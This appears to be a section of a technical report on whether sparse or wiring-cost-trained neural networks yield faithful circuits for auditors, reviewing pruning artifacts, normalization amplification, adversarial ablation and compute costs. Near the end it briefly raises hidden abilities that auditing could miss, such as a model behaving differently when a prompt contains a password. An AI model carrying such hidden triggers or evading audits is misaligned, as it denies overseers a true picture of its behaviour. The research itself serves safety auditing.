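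Soligo's team call their study of module functions preliminary. The grid worlds also suit the method unusually well, because the coordinates and moves for each axis are already separate inputs and outputs. That separation isn't built in when a network has to form its own intermediate concepts.

### When wiring is evidence of function

Complete separation explains much of the difference between these results. If no path of connections leads from a module to the up and down outputs, that module can't control vertical movement. An auditor can establish this from the wiring alone, for every possible input. Once a few connections cross the boundary, the proof fails. The auditor then needs to know how much information those connections can carry compared with what the task requires, which a modularity score doesn't measure.

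Even when modules are completely separate, we can tell what a module cannot do more reliably than what it does. An isolated module may do several jobs, or share one job with other modules. Using the same penalty, Liu and colleagues found separate modules for formulas with separate inputs, but in modular addition they found three modules that all contributed to the same sum.

The conditions that favour specialization are also less likely to hold in a language model than in a grid world. A language model's blocks read from and write to the same residual connections, so a module in one block usually has access to information from many other blocks. Features of text, such as a word's grammar, topic and tone, are also correlated, much like the digits in Béna and Goodman's harder version of the task. A wiring-cost penalty might still produce specialized modules, but a wiring diagram with clearly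 separated modules would be weak evidence that it had. The auditor would need to disable each module, compare the effect with that of disabling random groups of the same number of units, and repeat the comparison in a network trained without the penalty.

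## Whether small circuits show what a language model computes

Premise 4 is that the circuits an auditor extracts are the ones the network uses. Gao and colleagues, the OpenAI team behind the sparse Python models described earlier, came closest to testing this on language models. Their method limits the number of connections but does not penalize their length. The units have no positions, and every connection counts equally toward the limit. The results are therefore direct evidence about sparse wiring but only indirect evidence about short wiring.

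### A limit on the number of connections

The models are transformers built much like GPT-2. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. The number of weights kept starts high and usually falls over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it larger than the smallest weight kept.

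Unlike an L1 penalty, the limit doesn't depend on a connection's strength, so weights of 1 and 2 each count as one connection. It still discourages spreading a feature over many units, because each extra unit needs its own connections.

An auditor can also rely more on a missing connection in these models than in a BIMT diagram, where a missing line may stand for a weight too small to see. Nearly all the missing connections in these models have a weight of exactly zero. In a post titled *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls weight sparsity a very straightforward way to be sure that the interactions between units are sparse. However, it requires far more computation.

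### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao's team wrote 20 simple tasks, in each of which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one residual channel (one of the numbers that residual connections carry from block to block).

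For each task, a program learns a mask that switches each node on or off. Switching a node off replaces its activation with its average over the training text, a method called mean ablation. The program adjusts the mask to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of active nodes, without changing the model's weights. It then picks the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

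A sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one without the limit) that predicted its training text equally well. Wider sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights predicted text better and had even smaller circuits.

Part of the difference may come from the team's main measure of circuit size, which is the number of edges. In a dense model, nearly every possible edge exists. Ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 edges in a dense model, but might have only a dozen in a sparse one. The replication described below avoided this problem by counting nodes.

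Circuit size may also depend on when a network is made sparse. In Zhang's image classifiers, deleting weights after training did not shrink the circuits, and in a second classifier, DeiT-B, deleting 70% of the weights enlarged them by 3.75 percentage points. But *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports circuits with up to 100 times fewer edges after extra training made a finished model's attention sparse. Those edges join whole attention heads and blocks, so the figure isn't comparable with the 16-fold reduction.

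### Two circuits explained by hand

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also explained three circuits by hand. They spent about a working day on each and chose ones that looked simple, so these are probably among the easiest to explain.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons near the start of the model respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind opened the string.

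Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value, the content it passes on. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends mostly to the token with a large key, the opening quotation mark. The head copies that mark's type to the last token, where the model uses it to choose the matching mark.

This circuit passed several tests. It did the task almost perfectly when the team ablated every other node. When they ablated only the nodes found by pruning, performance on the tasks collapsed. The team also tested their claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value for all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. So the simplification accounts for most of the query's effect, about 82%, but not all of it.

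The second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is the bracket counter described earlier. One attention head averages the signal for open brackets, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold, which determines whether the model outputs one closing bracket or two.

Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model closes it with one bracket. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model uses two. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model wrongly closes it with one bracket, as the team predicted. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, because it raises the average to 0.2. When the team tested this, the model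 did close the flat list with two brackets.

These predictions are the best evidence for premise 4, because the team tested the one about long lists on the whole model, with nothing ablated. The size of the effect also followed the activation of the channel that carries the average. However, long lists confused dense models of similar ability too. This makes the discovery more useful but slightly weaker as evidence for this circuit, since many models may share the flaw.

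The team also simplified this circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two nodes to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition when used freely, and they ran extra checks to show that their rescaling was probably harmless.

### A circuit for a task that makes no sense

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication of this work. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

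The main result mostly held up. For both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. Drori counted nodes, so the difference doesn't depend on counting edges. For question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

Drori then tested the pruning program on a nonsensical task that the model had never learned. After a male name and a short phrase, the next word had to be "is", and after a female name it had to be "when". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

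This is possible because the program has so many circuits to choose from. A model with 10,000 nodes contains more than 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30 nodes. Some of these sets may produce almost any simple behaviour when all the other nodes are switched off, and the program searches for those sets. Drori mentions earlier work in which similar masks did well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights.

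The real task did need only a third as many nodes, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. A nonsense task could serve as a control, as shuffled networks do for modularity. If a real behaviour needs far fewer nodes than an invented one, the model probably contains some machinery for it. But an auditor could draw and explain a circuit of 30 nodes, so small size alone is poor evidence that the model uses a circuit.

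### When pruning changes what a node does

Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. In the pruned model, one node in the "him" or "her" circuit was negative for female names and close to zero for male ones. In the full model, it was positive for male names and close to zero for female ones.

This example may be less serious than it looks. If one of the ablated inputs added the same amount for every name, removing it would lower both values but leave the gap between male and female names unchanged, so the node would still carry the same information.

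A shift can't explain the other two examples. In one, a node's activation at the end of the sentence recorded the gender of the first person in the pruned model, but did not depend on the first person at all in the full model. In the other, a node separated questions from statements only after pruning. An auditor who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would have the wrong labels for the model that people use.

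Pruning can also replace one mechanism with another. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last word to the name. One pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. It therefore left out the mechanism the full model uses to find the name.

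The most useful test for an auditor uses new inputs. In the task with two people, Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, such as "When Leo arrived, Mia greeted him." Two rules give the right pronoun for these sentences. One matches the first person's gender, and the other uses the opposite of the second person's gender. If Alex, a man, replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her".

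The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it must mostly use something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched, which means they followed the second rule. An auditor with one of these circuits would confidently predict the wrong behaviour. Every run used the same settings, so the rule the auditor saw depended on the random starting point.

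Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault, and that the results reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. That is fair, since a model can be easy to understand even if one tool misdescribes it. But the main evidence that sparse models are more readable is that their circuits are smaller, and the circuits were measured with the same kind of pruning. Drori therefore suggests designing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to do well on it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the 16-fold reduction describes circuits that can do a task, which may not be the circuits the model uses.

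Another important difference between the replication and the original is that Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori now thinks that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post reports that setting nodes to zero generally gave larger circuits in their experiments, so the effect of this choice may depend on the model.

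### How normalization amplifies what survives

LayerNorm, GPT-2's normalization layer, may cause part of the problem. When an auditor ablates some of the nodes that feed it, the spread of the activations usually shrinks. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining activations larger.

Suppose that 20 nodes each push the activations 0.3 towards the correct answer, for a total of 6, and that the other activations have a combined size of 8 in unrelated directions. The overall size is √(6² + 8²) = 10. For simplicity, suppose normalization divides by the overall size, and that a circuit keeps only two of the nodes and a tenth of the other activations.

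| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit with frozen normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards the correct answer | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overall size | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalization divides by | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Push after normalization | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 95% | 95% | 57% |

The last row assumes that the model chooses between two answers and that the gap between their scores is five times the normalized push. The circuit keeps only two of the 20 nodes that produce the answer in the full model, yet it performs just as well, so an auditor would conclude that those two nodes produce the answer by themselves.

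Researchers had noticed this effect on a smaller scale. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that ablating a single attention head in the last layer can reduce the overall size by around 5%, and that zero ablation changes the size more than other kinds of ablation do. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that the resulting amplification makes ablated components look less important than they are. Pruning removes nearly all the nodes at once, so the amplification can be much stronger.

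The obvious fix is to freeze the normalization. Drori ran the full model first, recorded the number that each LayerNorm divided by, and made the pruned model use the same numbers. As expected, the circuits became much larger at the same loss. On sentences where both people had the same gender, they did better in the larger of two models but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the smaller one. Drori tuned the pruning program only once for each model and task, so unlucky settings for one model may explain the difference. Freezing removes a distortion, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

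Freezing the LayerNorm scale also leaves some self-repair in place. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads are backups that contribute more when the heads they back up are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether LayerNorm amplification fully explained this increase. With the scale frozen, the known backup heads kept 81% of their extra contribution, while the contribution of other components fell. Even after correcting for normalization, an auditor who ablates a circuit and sees little damage may therefore have removed a part that has a backup.

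Gao's models use a simpler normalization that divides by the overall size without subtracting the average, so the same amplification could occur there. The team's pruning program can also amplify the final scores directly. After finding a circuit, it multiplies them by one fitted number and adds another, because pruned models often assign too much or too little probability to their answers. The team write that it is unclear whether this is justified in general. In the example above, multiplying the scores by 10 would restore the circuit's 95% even with frozen normalization.

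A more permanent repair is to build models without normalization that depends on the input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes replacing all 25 normalization layers in a GPT-2-sized model with fixed scales, one at a time, during extra training. The loss rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056, so the repair seems to do little harm to performance at that size. This doesn't show that pruning such a model gives more faithful circuits, and Drori's mixed results with frozen normalization are a reason for caution.

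### Choosing ablations that do the most damage

Besides normalization, cancellation between nodes can make a small circuit look better than it is. Suppose node A raises the score of a wrong answer by 5 and node B lowers it by 5. Switching off both leaves the score unchanged, so a pruning program can discard both as unimportant. But the model depends on B, because without it A would make the model give the wrong answer.

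Switching off only some of the discarded nodes would reveal the mistake, because if the nodes don't matter, it should make no difference which of them are on. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a small, dense language model into about 10,000 simple pieces and searched for the pieces behind particular predictions. A second program, called an adversary, then chose which of the discarded pieces to switch off, fully or partly, to do the most damage.

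In one example, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". Pruning without an adversary left only six pieces, which formed two simple paths, one carrying the fact that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb. With all the other pieces switched off, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The adversary reduced that probability to below 0.0005.

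The six pieces seem to be part of the model's computation, since they also appear in larger circuits that withstand attack better. But they leave out whatever keeps the model from choosing other words. An auditor should be suspicious of a circuit that outperforms the model it comes from, because pruning may have removed parts that normally make other answers more likely.

Switching off random selections of pieces during pruning gave a circuit of 14 pieces whose probability under attack was also below 0.0005. When Bushnaq and colleagues included the adversary in the search, the circuit grew to 150 pieces and kept a probability of 0.443 under attack, still below the model's own 0.586.

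The second example shows that an ordinary test can be badly misleading. The model had to close an angle bracket. Removing the outputs of one attention layer at the last position reduced the full model's probability of a closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the layer was clearly important. Removing the same outputs from the extracted circuit, with all other pieces switched off, left the probability near 1. It fell to 0.021 only with the adversary.

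These results challenge an argument that Gao and colleagues make for mean ablation. They accept that mean ablation can push a model into unusual states, but expect this to harm performance much more often than it helps, so it would rarely make circuits look better than they are. This is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but a pruning program tries many ablations and keeps those that help. The argument may still be right for their models, because neither Drori's circuits nor those of Bushnaq's team came from mean ablation in a sparse Python model.

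One problem with adversarial ablation is that it isn't clear how much attack a faithful circuit should withstand. In a wider test of the model's outputs, Bushnaq's team found that they differed from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps of attack and by 25.3 after 160, on a scale where deleting every weight matrix gives about 67. A commenter on Drori's post who uses this method points out that an adversary with too much freedom can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's scheme makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of texts.

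The larger circuits are also much harder to read. Bushnaq and colleagues trace the main paths through the 150 pieces used for a single word in a short sentence, but they do not try to explain all the pieces. If the circuits in weight-sparse models grow by a similar factor under the same test, they will lose much of their appeal to auditors. It will be the best evidence yet for sparse training if they stay small.

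### Testing what a node means

A circuit can contain the right nodes even if the labels for what they compute are wrong. Ablation shows which parts matter for a behaviour, but according to a write-up of causal scrubbing, it doesn't show what information each part handles. The method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests both by replacing activations with values that the same nodes take on other inputs, instead of with zero or an average.

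In the circuit for closing strings, for example, an auditor may claim that one neuron records only whether the opening mark is single or double. If that is right, replacing the neuron's activation with its activation on any other text with the same kind of mark should not change the model's behaviour. If the behaviour does change, the neuron must carry other information that matters. If the auditor claims that another node is irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any text should also leave the behaviour unchanged.

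The second condition is stricter than mean ablation. Suppose a node is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half. Mean ablation always sets it to 1, which may not disrupt later parts of the network. Causal scrubbing sets it to 0 or 2 at random, so the circuit has to work with both.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. To explore the first condition, they restricted every node in a circuit to two values. This often worked, but some nodes need more than two. In the bracket circuit, one node takes different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one.

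They still think that full confidence in a circuit requires some version of causal scrubbing. Drori agrees that the idea is on the right track but suspects that it may be too strict. Drori also tried a simpler measure, the number of the full model's 20 most important nodes that appeared in the extracted circuit, and every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had activations with no obvious pattern, and they may only have kept other activations within their normal range. A faithful circuit might have to include many such nodes, even though they would add little to an auditor's understanding.

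One shortcut for testing a circuit is to replace activations only with those from a nearly identical prompt. Gao's team found that circuits score well on this test more easily, but that the test misses parts of the computation. In the task about sets and strings, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the part of the circuit that copies the name is equally active in both and the test can't detect it.

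### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

The choice of test can greatly change the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* re-examined a published circuit that had chosen the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. The original researchers had measured this by ablating the nodes outside the circuit. Ablating the edges instead gave a very different result.

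*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in newer models. It uses extra training to concentrate a behaviour into fewer edges, and tests the circuits by inserting activations from an altered prompt. The circuits for one task worked in all three models under this test, which was also used to find them, but under mean ablation they scored 0 in two models and 0.92 in the third.

The paper also compared removing a circuit with removing an equal number of random edges. In the task of working out which of two people received something, removing the circuit typically reduced accuracy to 0.52, while removing random edges left it at 0.98. The circuits were therefore important, but they were not always the smallest possible. In five of the seven cases small enough to check every subset, a smaller set of edges also passed the test.

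Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examined the problem in weight-sparse models trained on simple logical proofs. They compared the circuits in a dense model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights set to zero. The rules behind each proof were known in advance, so an unclear task could not explain differences between the circuits.

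When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections in the two models' circuits, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap was much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but much of that agreement came from ties. Many heads had equal scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule picked the same ones in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply.

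An auditor can still learn something reliable from a small circuit, even though the pruning that produced it is unreliable, by treating the circuit as a guess and checking it against the model itself. Some of the proofs combined two simple rules, such as first proving "p and q" and then using it to prove "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu identified the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its simple steps. When they ablated those components in the sparse model and left everything else running, accuracy fell on combined proofs but stayed mostly intact on simple ones. Like the bracket predictions, this test used the model itself to check a claim that came from a pruned circuit.

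## What sparse and local wiring costs in accuracy and computing

A network trained with a wiring penalty usually fits its task a little worse. Liu and colleagues say that BIMT lowers performance only modestly or not at all. Their results look better when measured by accuracy than by loss.

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |
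| Two crescents | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Two separate formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Sums of squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Unknown factor (transformer) | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |

Accuracy fell only on handwritten digits, by half a percentage point, which meant a third more mistakes. Loss rose on every task scored by loss, by 28% for the two separate formulas, about 8-fold for the sums of squares and 11-fold for the distance.

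This kind of damage may not show up in accuracy, which only measures how often the right answer gets the highest score. Suppose a network gives the right digit a probability of 99%, and a penalized version gives it 60%. Both are correct, so accuracy doesn't change. But the usual loss for such tasks, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.01 to 0.51. So even on the tasks where accuracy stayed at 100%, the penalty may have made the networks less certain and easier to push into a mistake.

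The large multiples also exaggerate the harm, because the original losses were tiny. For the formulas, the loss is the average squared error, so its square root is roughly the size of a typical error. In the distance task, the typical error rose from about 0.011 to 0.036 on distances of up to 2.8, a change many users wouldn't notice.

Penalizing connection length may not be what raises the loss. When Liu's team compared BIMT with its components on one formula, BIMT had a higher loss than the network without a penalty but a lower loss than L1 alone.

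### Memory and time for swaps

The length penalty adds little computation because it only multiplies each weight's penalty by a fixed number. Swapping neurons adds more, because testing k important neurons against all n neurons in each of L layers takes about n × k × L trials. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons and k = 30, the value Liu's team used for modular addition, that is about 300,000 trials each time training pauses for swaps.

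Nainani measured the effect on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Training with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory and took much longer, and Nainani attributes the extra time to the swaps rather than the distance calculation. The trained BIMT network took 65.77 seconds to classify 500,000 images, 1.7% longer than the L1 network's 64.65 seconds. Neither the swaps nor the penalty operates after training, so this difference may have another cause.

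### Why sparse language models need so much computing

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Matrix size alone could account for a factor like this. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a matrix needs 1,000 times as many entries as a dense one to hold the same number of nonzero weights. A processor that works through every entry then does 1,000 times the work, nearly all of it multiplying by zero.

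Skipping the zeros is hard on GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, because they get most of their speed from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On the H100, a widely used GPU, tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries, of which about 33 are nonzero in the sparsest models. The GPU can multiply the whole block on its tensor cores, zeros included, or use its slower circuits to multiply only the nonzero weights. Gao's team found the slower circuits more efficient only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

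A chip built for sparse models would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could never be as efficient as a chip for dense ones. A dense chip can move numbers in regular blocks, while a sparse chip has to send each weight separately to the circuit that needs it. The wires for this take up space that could have held more circuits, so a network with few connections can end up needing more wiring on the chip.

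During training, a weight set to zero can become nonzero again, so the program still has to calculate how every weight should change and store running averages of those changes. The models also usually start dense and lose weights over the first half of training, so much of the work happens before they are fully sparse. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so more data doesn't remove the trade-off.

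Better software can recover part of the loss. *Flash-LLM* (2023) describes a program that multiplies matrices 1.4 times as fast as standard dense software when 70% of the weights are zero, and 2.1 times as fast when 90% are. But a matrix with 90% zeros needs only a tenth of the multiplications, so most of the possible speedup is lost. The program is for running trained models, so it doesn't reduce the computing needed to train them.

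Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, report speedups of about 20% for both training and running models with billions of parameters. They penalized large activations, which made over 99% of the activations inside certain blocks zero with negligible harm to performance. This leaves fewer active units to examine for any one token, but the model keeps all its connections.

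Gao and colleagues conclude that it won't be feasible to use their method to train an interpretable frontier model or to explain an existing one completely. They have not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, and to learn from such models what to look for in larger ones.

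The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times doesn't apply to wiring-cost penalties. BIMT leaves most weights small but not exactly zero, and a GPU can process the resulting ordinary-sized matrices at full speed. No one knows how much ability a large language model would lose under such a penalty.

### When a wiring cost improves accuracy

A wiring cost doesn't always reduce performance. Clune's evolved networks classified slightly more images correctly when wiring had a cost, and Zhang, Moore and colleagues found a similar benefit in trained networks (*Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, 2025).

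The recurrent networks had 131 units, placed at random positions around a circle. Fewer than 10% of the possible connections between units could exist at once. During training, the program repeatedly removed some connections and added the same number elsewhere. In one version, the loss included a wiring-cost penalty, and new connections were more likely to be short. The baseline was an equally sparse network without the penalty or the bias toward short connections.

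Zhang and Moore's team tested four kinds of recurrent network, with three methods of replacing connections, on recognising handwritten digits, phases of a hand gesture, or activities such as walking and falling. Accuracy was generally higher with the wiring cost. The wiring cost could also give higher accuracy than an L1 penalty, so the benefit did not come only from discouraging large weights.

For one kind of network on the activity task, accuracy rose as the penalty grew stronger, then levelled off and finally fell. Modularity peaked near the same strength as accuracy. Up to about that strength, the network became more modular without losing accuracy.

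It isn't obvious why short connections should help when the positions are random and unrelated to the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distance limits the number of arrangements training has to search, which makes a good one easier to find. The design probably helps too, because every unit receives all the inputs directly and connects directly to the output. The network therefore needs long connections less than one in which information has to travel across a layer.

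The result suggests that someone who has already accepted the drawbacks of sparsity may be able to favour short connections without further drawbacks. It doesn't show that a network with a wiring cost can match a dense one, because the baseline was already sparse.

### Cheaper routes to sparse circuits

Dense models need so much less computing that developers will probably keep using them. Several methods try to get the benefits of sparse wiring from a model that is already trained.

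Gao's team connected a dense model to a sparse one with "bridges". Each bridge is a pair of simple functions, one that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that does the reverse. There is a bridge before every attention block and every block that processes tokens separately. The team trained the sparse model and the bridges together to match the dense model's activations. They also trained them to keep predictions close to the dense model's when one model runs the early blocks and the other takes over at a bridge.

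The team tested whether an explanation of the sparse model could be used to control the dense one. They gave a four-layer dense model code in which a string opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records the type of mark and calculated how its value would change if the mark were single. When they used the bridge to apply that change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second task, they tried to make the dense model end a line with a colon, and the probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

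These results are preliminary, and they show only that the two models represent some of the same information at the bridges. The dense model could still use that information differently between one bridge and the next. The method also requires training a sparse model, which is the step that uses the most computing. Gao and colleagues propose reducing this by covering only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. An auditor would then need to know in advance which behaviours to cover.

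*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a method that works on much larger models, of up to 7 billion parameters. The method adds a gate to every possible attention link between two tokens, and extra training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. The penalty on open gates rises when the loss is under the limit and falls when it is over. Developers could use a wiring-cost penalty the same way, by choosing how much loss to accept and then finding the wiring with the lowest penalty within that limit.

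The larger model, OLMo-7B, kept 0.44% of its attention links, roughly one or two per token in each attention head, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287. The paper describes this as retaining the original loss. The two losses are close, but the model now gives the correct next token a probability about 5% lower on average, in relative terms. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.501. Before this training, the researchers needed 61 attention heads to explain most of how GPT-2 copies a letter from an earlier sequence, and afterward they needed 9.

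The auditor can now see which tokens exchange information, a pattern that BIMT's penalty does not simplify. But the weights remain dense, and they determine which links open and what information travels through them. They also do all the processing within each token. The paper does not establish how well the method works on tasks that need many links or very distant ones.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make the weights themselves sparse. They replace a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

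$$W \approx AB$$

This creates new units between A and B. Each reads from a few of the original inputs and writes to a few of the original outputs, so an auditor can ablate it like any other node.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse decompositions gave a loss of 3.90, and adjusting the remaining nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train the other model. The decomposed model's circuits were necessary for all four tasks tested, while ablating the circuits of the model trained from the start did almost no damage on two of them.

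That comparison leaves out the text used to train GPT-2, which is reasonable if the dense model already exists. A more important limitation is that the decomposed model was only about 68% sparse, while Gao's sparsest models had 99.9% of their weights at zero. Yan's team also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. They warn against assuming that each new unit works independently or has a single meaning.

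The decomposition is also an approximation, and it is least accurate on rare patterns of activation, where an auditor may most need accuracy. By default, the program chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of text, so it fits the patterns common in that sample most closely. Yan's team also tried a version that uses no text and treats all patterns equally. At 75% sparsity, this version stayed closer to the original weights, with a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415 for the default. Yet at high sparsity, the default version predicted text better, partly by allowing larger errors on rare patterns.

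### Losses that an average hides

Making a network sparse can damage some of its abilities much more than others. In Siyu Zhang's pruned image classifier, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% before retraining, making them the worst affected of the 100 classes Zhang examined. The classifier recognises 1,000 classes, so a 44-point fall in one class lowers average accuracy by only 0.044 points.

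On average, retraining restores much of the accuracy lost to pruning. After Zhang retrained the classifier with 70% of its weights deleted, it was 80.4% accurate, compared with 81.6% for an unpruned copy retrained in the same way. The pruned classifier matched the unpruned copy when half its weights were deleted, but its accuracy was 61.5% when 90% were deleted.

The damage was still uneven after retraining. At 90% deletion, classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.4. The correlation remained when Zhang controlled for six other factors, including how many training images each class had and how uncertain the original model was about it. If the same is true of language models, abilities that depend on many parts of the network would be most at risk, and those may include the complex ones an auditor cares about.

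In a language model, the average loss can hide even more. OLMo's rise of 0.047 could come from a slight rise on every token, or from a rise of 4.7 on one token in a hundred and no change on the rest. A rise of 4.7 makes the correct token about 110 times less likely, so the model could have lost some abilities completely. If an ability matters on only one token in a million, a rise of 4.7 on those tokens would add less than 0.000005 to the average, far too little to notice.

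Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models mostly predict the same tokens poorly. The match is about as close as between two dense models that started from different random weights. This makes a large, general shift in abilities less likely, but a correlation over ordinary text is weak evidence about abilities that such text rarely requires.

Many of the abilities an auditor worries about are rare in this sense. A model might seldom need to write a working cyberattack, or might behave differently only when a prompt contains a certain password. Whether losing such an ability is a problem depends on which model people will use. If they use the sparse model, a dangerous ability that is really gone is no longer a threat, and the main concern is that useful rare abilities may be gone too. If they use the dense model and the auditor studies a sparse copy, the auditor could explain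 the copy perfectly and still miss an ability that only the dense model has.

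## Where computation can move when wires are priced

Premise 5 is that nothing important happens outside the circuits an auditor extracts. Rare abilities are the hardest test of this premise because they lower the average loss so little. A wiring-cost penalty may remove the connections a rare ability uses, or training may keep the ability by running it through connections that another ability already uses.

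### Three options for a rare ability

A calculation with invented numbers shows when each outcome gives the lowest total loss. Suppose a language model occasionally has to translate French, and losing this ability would raise the average loss by 0.02. A separate circuit for French has a wiring cost of 10. If French instead shared some of the connections the model uses to translate Spanish, its extra wiring cost would fall to 4, but the two languages would sometimes interfere with each other, adding 0.004 to the loss.

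| Option | Added to the total loss | λ = 0.0005 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circuit | 10λ | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Shared circuit | 4λ + 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| No French | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

A separate circuit is best while 10λ is less than 4λ + 0.004, or when λ is below about 0.00067. Sharing is then best until λ reaches 0.004, and above that the model does better without French. If sharing were impossible, the model would lose French at λ = 0.002, so sharing allows it to keep the ability under a penalty up to twice as strong.

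How often an ability is used matters as much as the strength of the penalty. If French came up a quarter as often, its value would fall to 0.005 and the interference to 0.001. At λ = 0.0005, sharing would then be best, with a total of 0.003 compared with 0.005 for either alternative. If French came up a tenth as often, removing it would be best. One network could therefore have separate circuits for common abilities, shared circuits for rarer ones, and none for the rarest. An auditor who checked the method only on common abilities would find separate circuits and might wrongly expect the same of the rest.

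The result assumes that interference is low and that sharing saves wire. With these wiring costs, sharing is never the best option if interference adds more than 0.012 to the loss. Sharing saved no wire for features A and B in the earlier example, and it can use more when the two circuits are far apart. The calculation also assumes that training finds the best option. It shows how relocation could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

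### Computing with shared neurons

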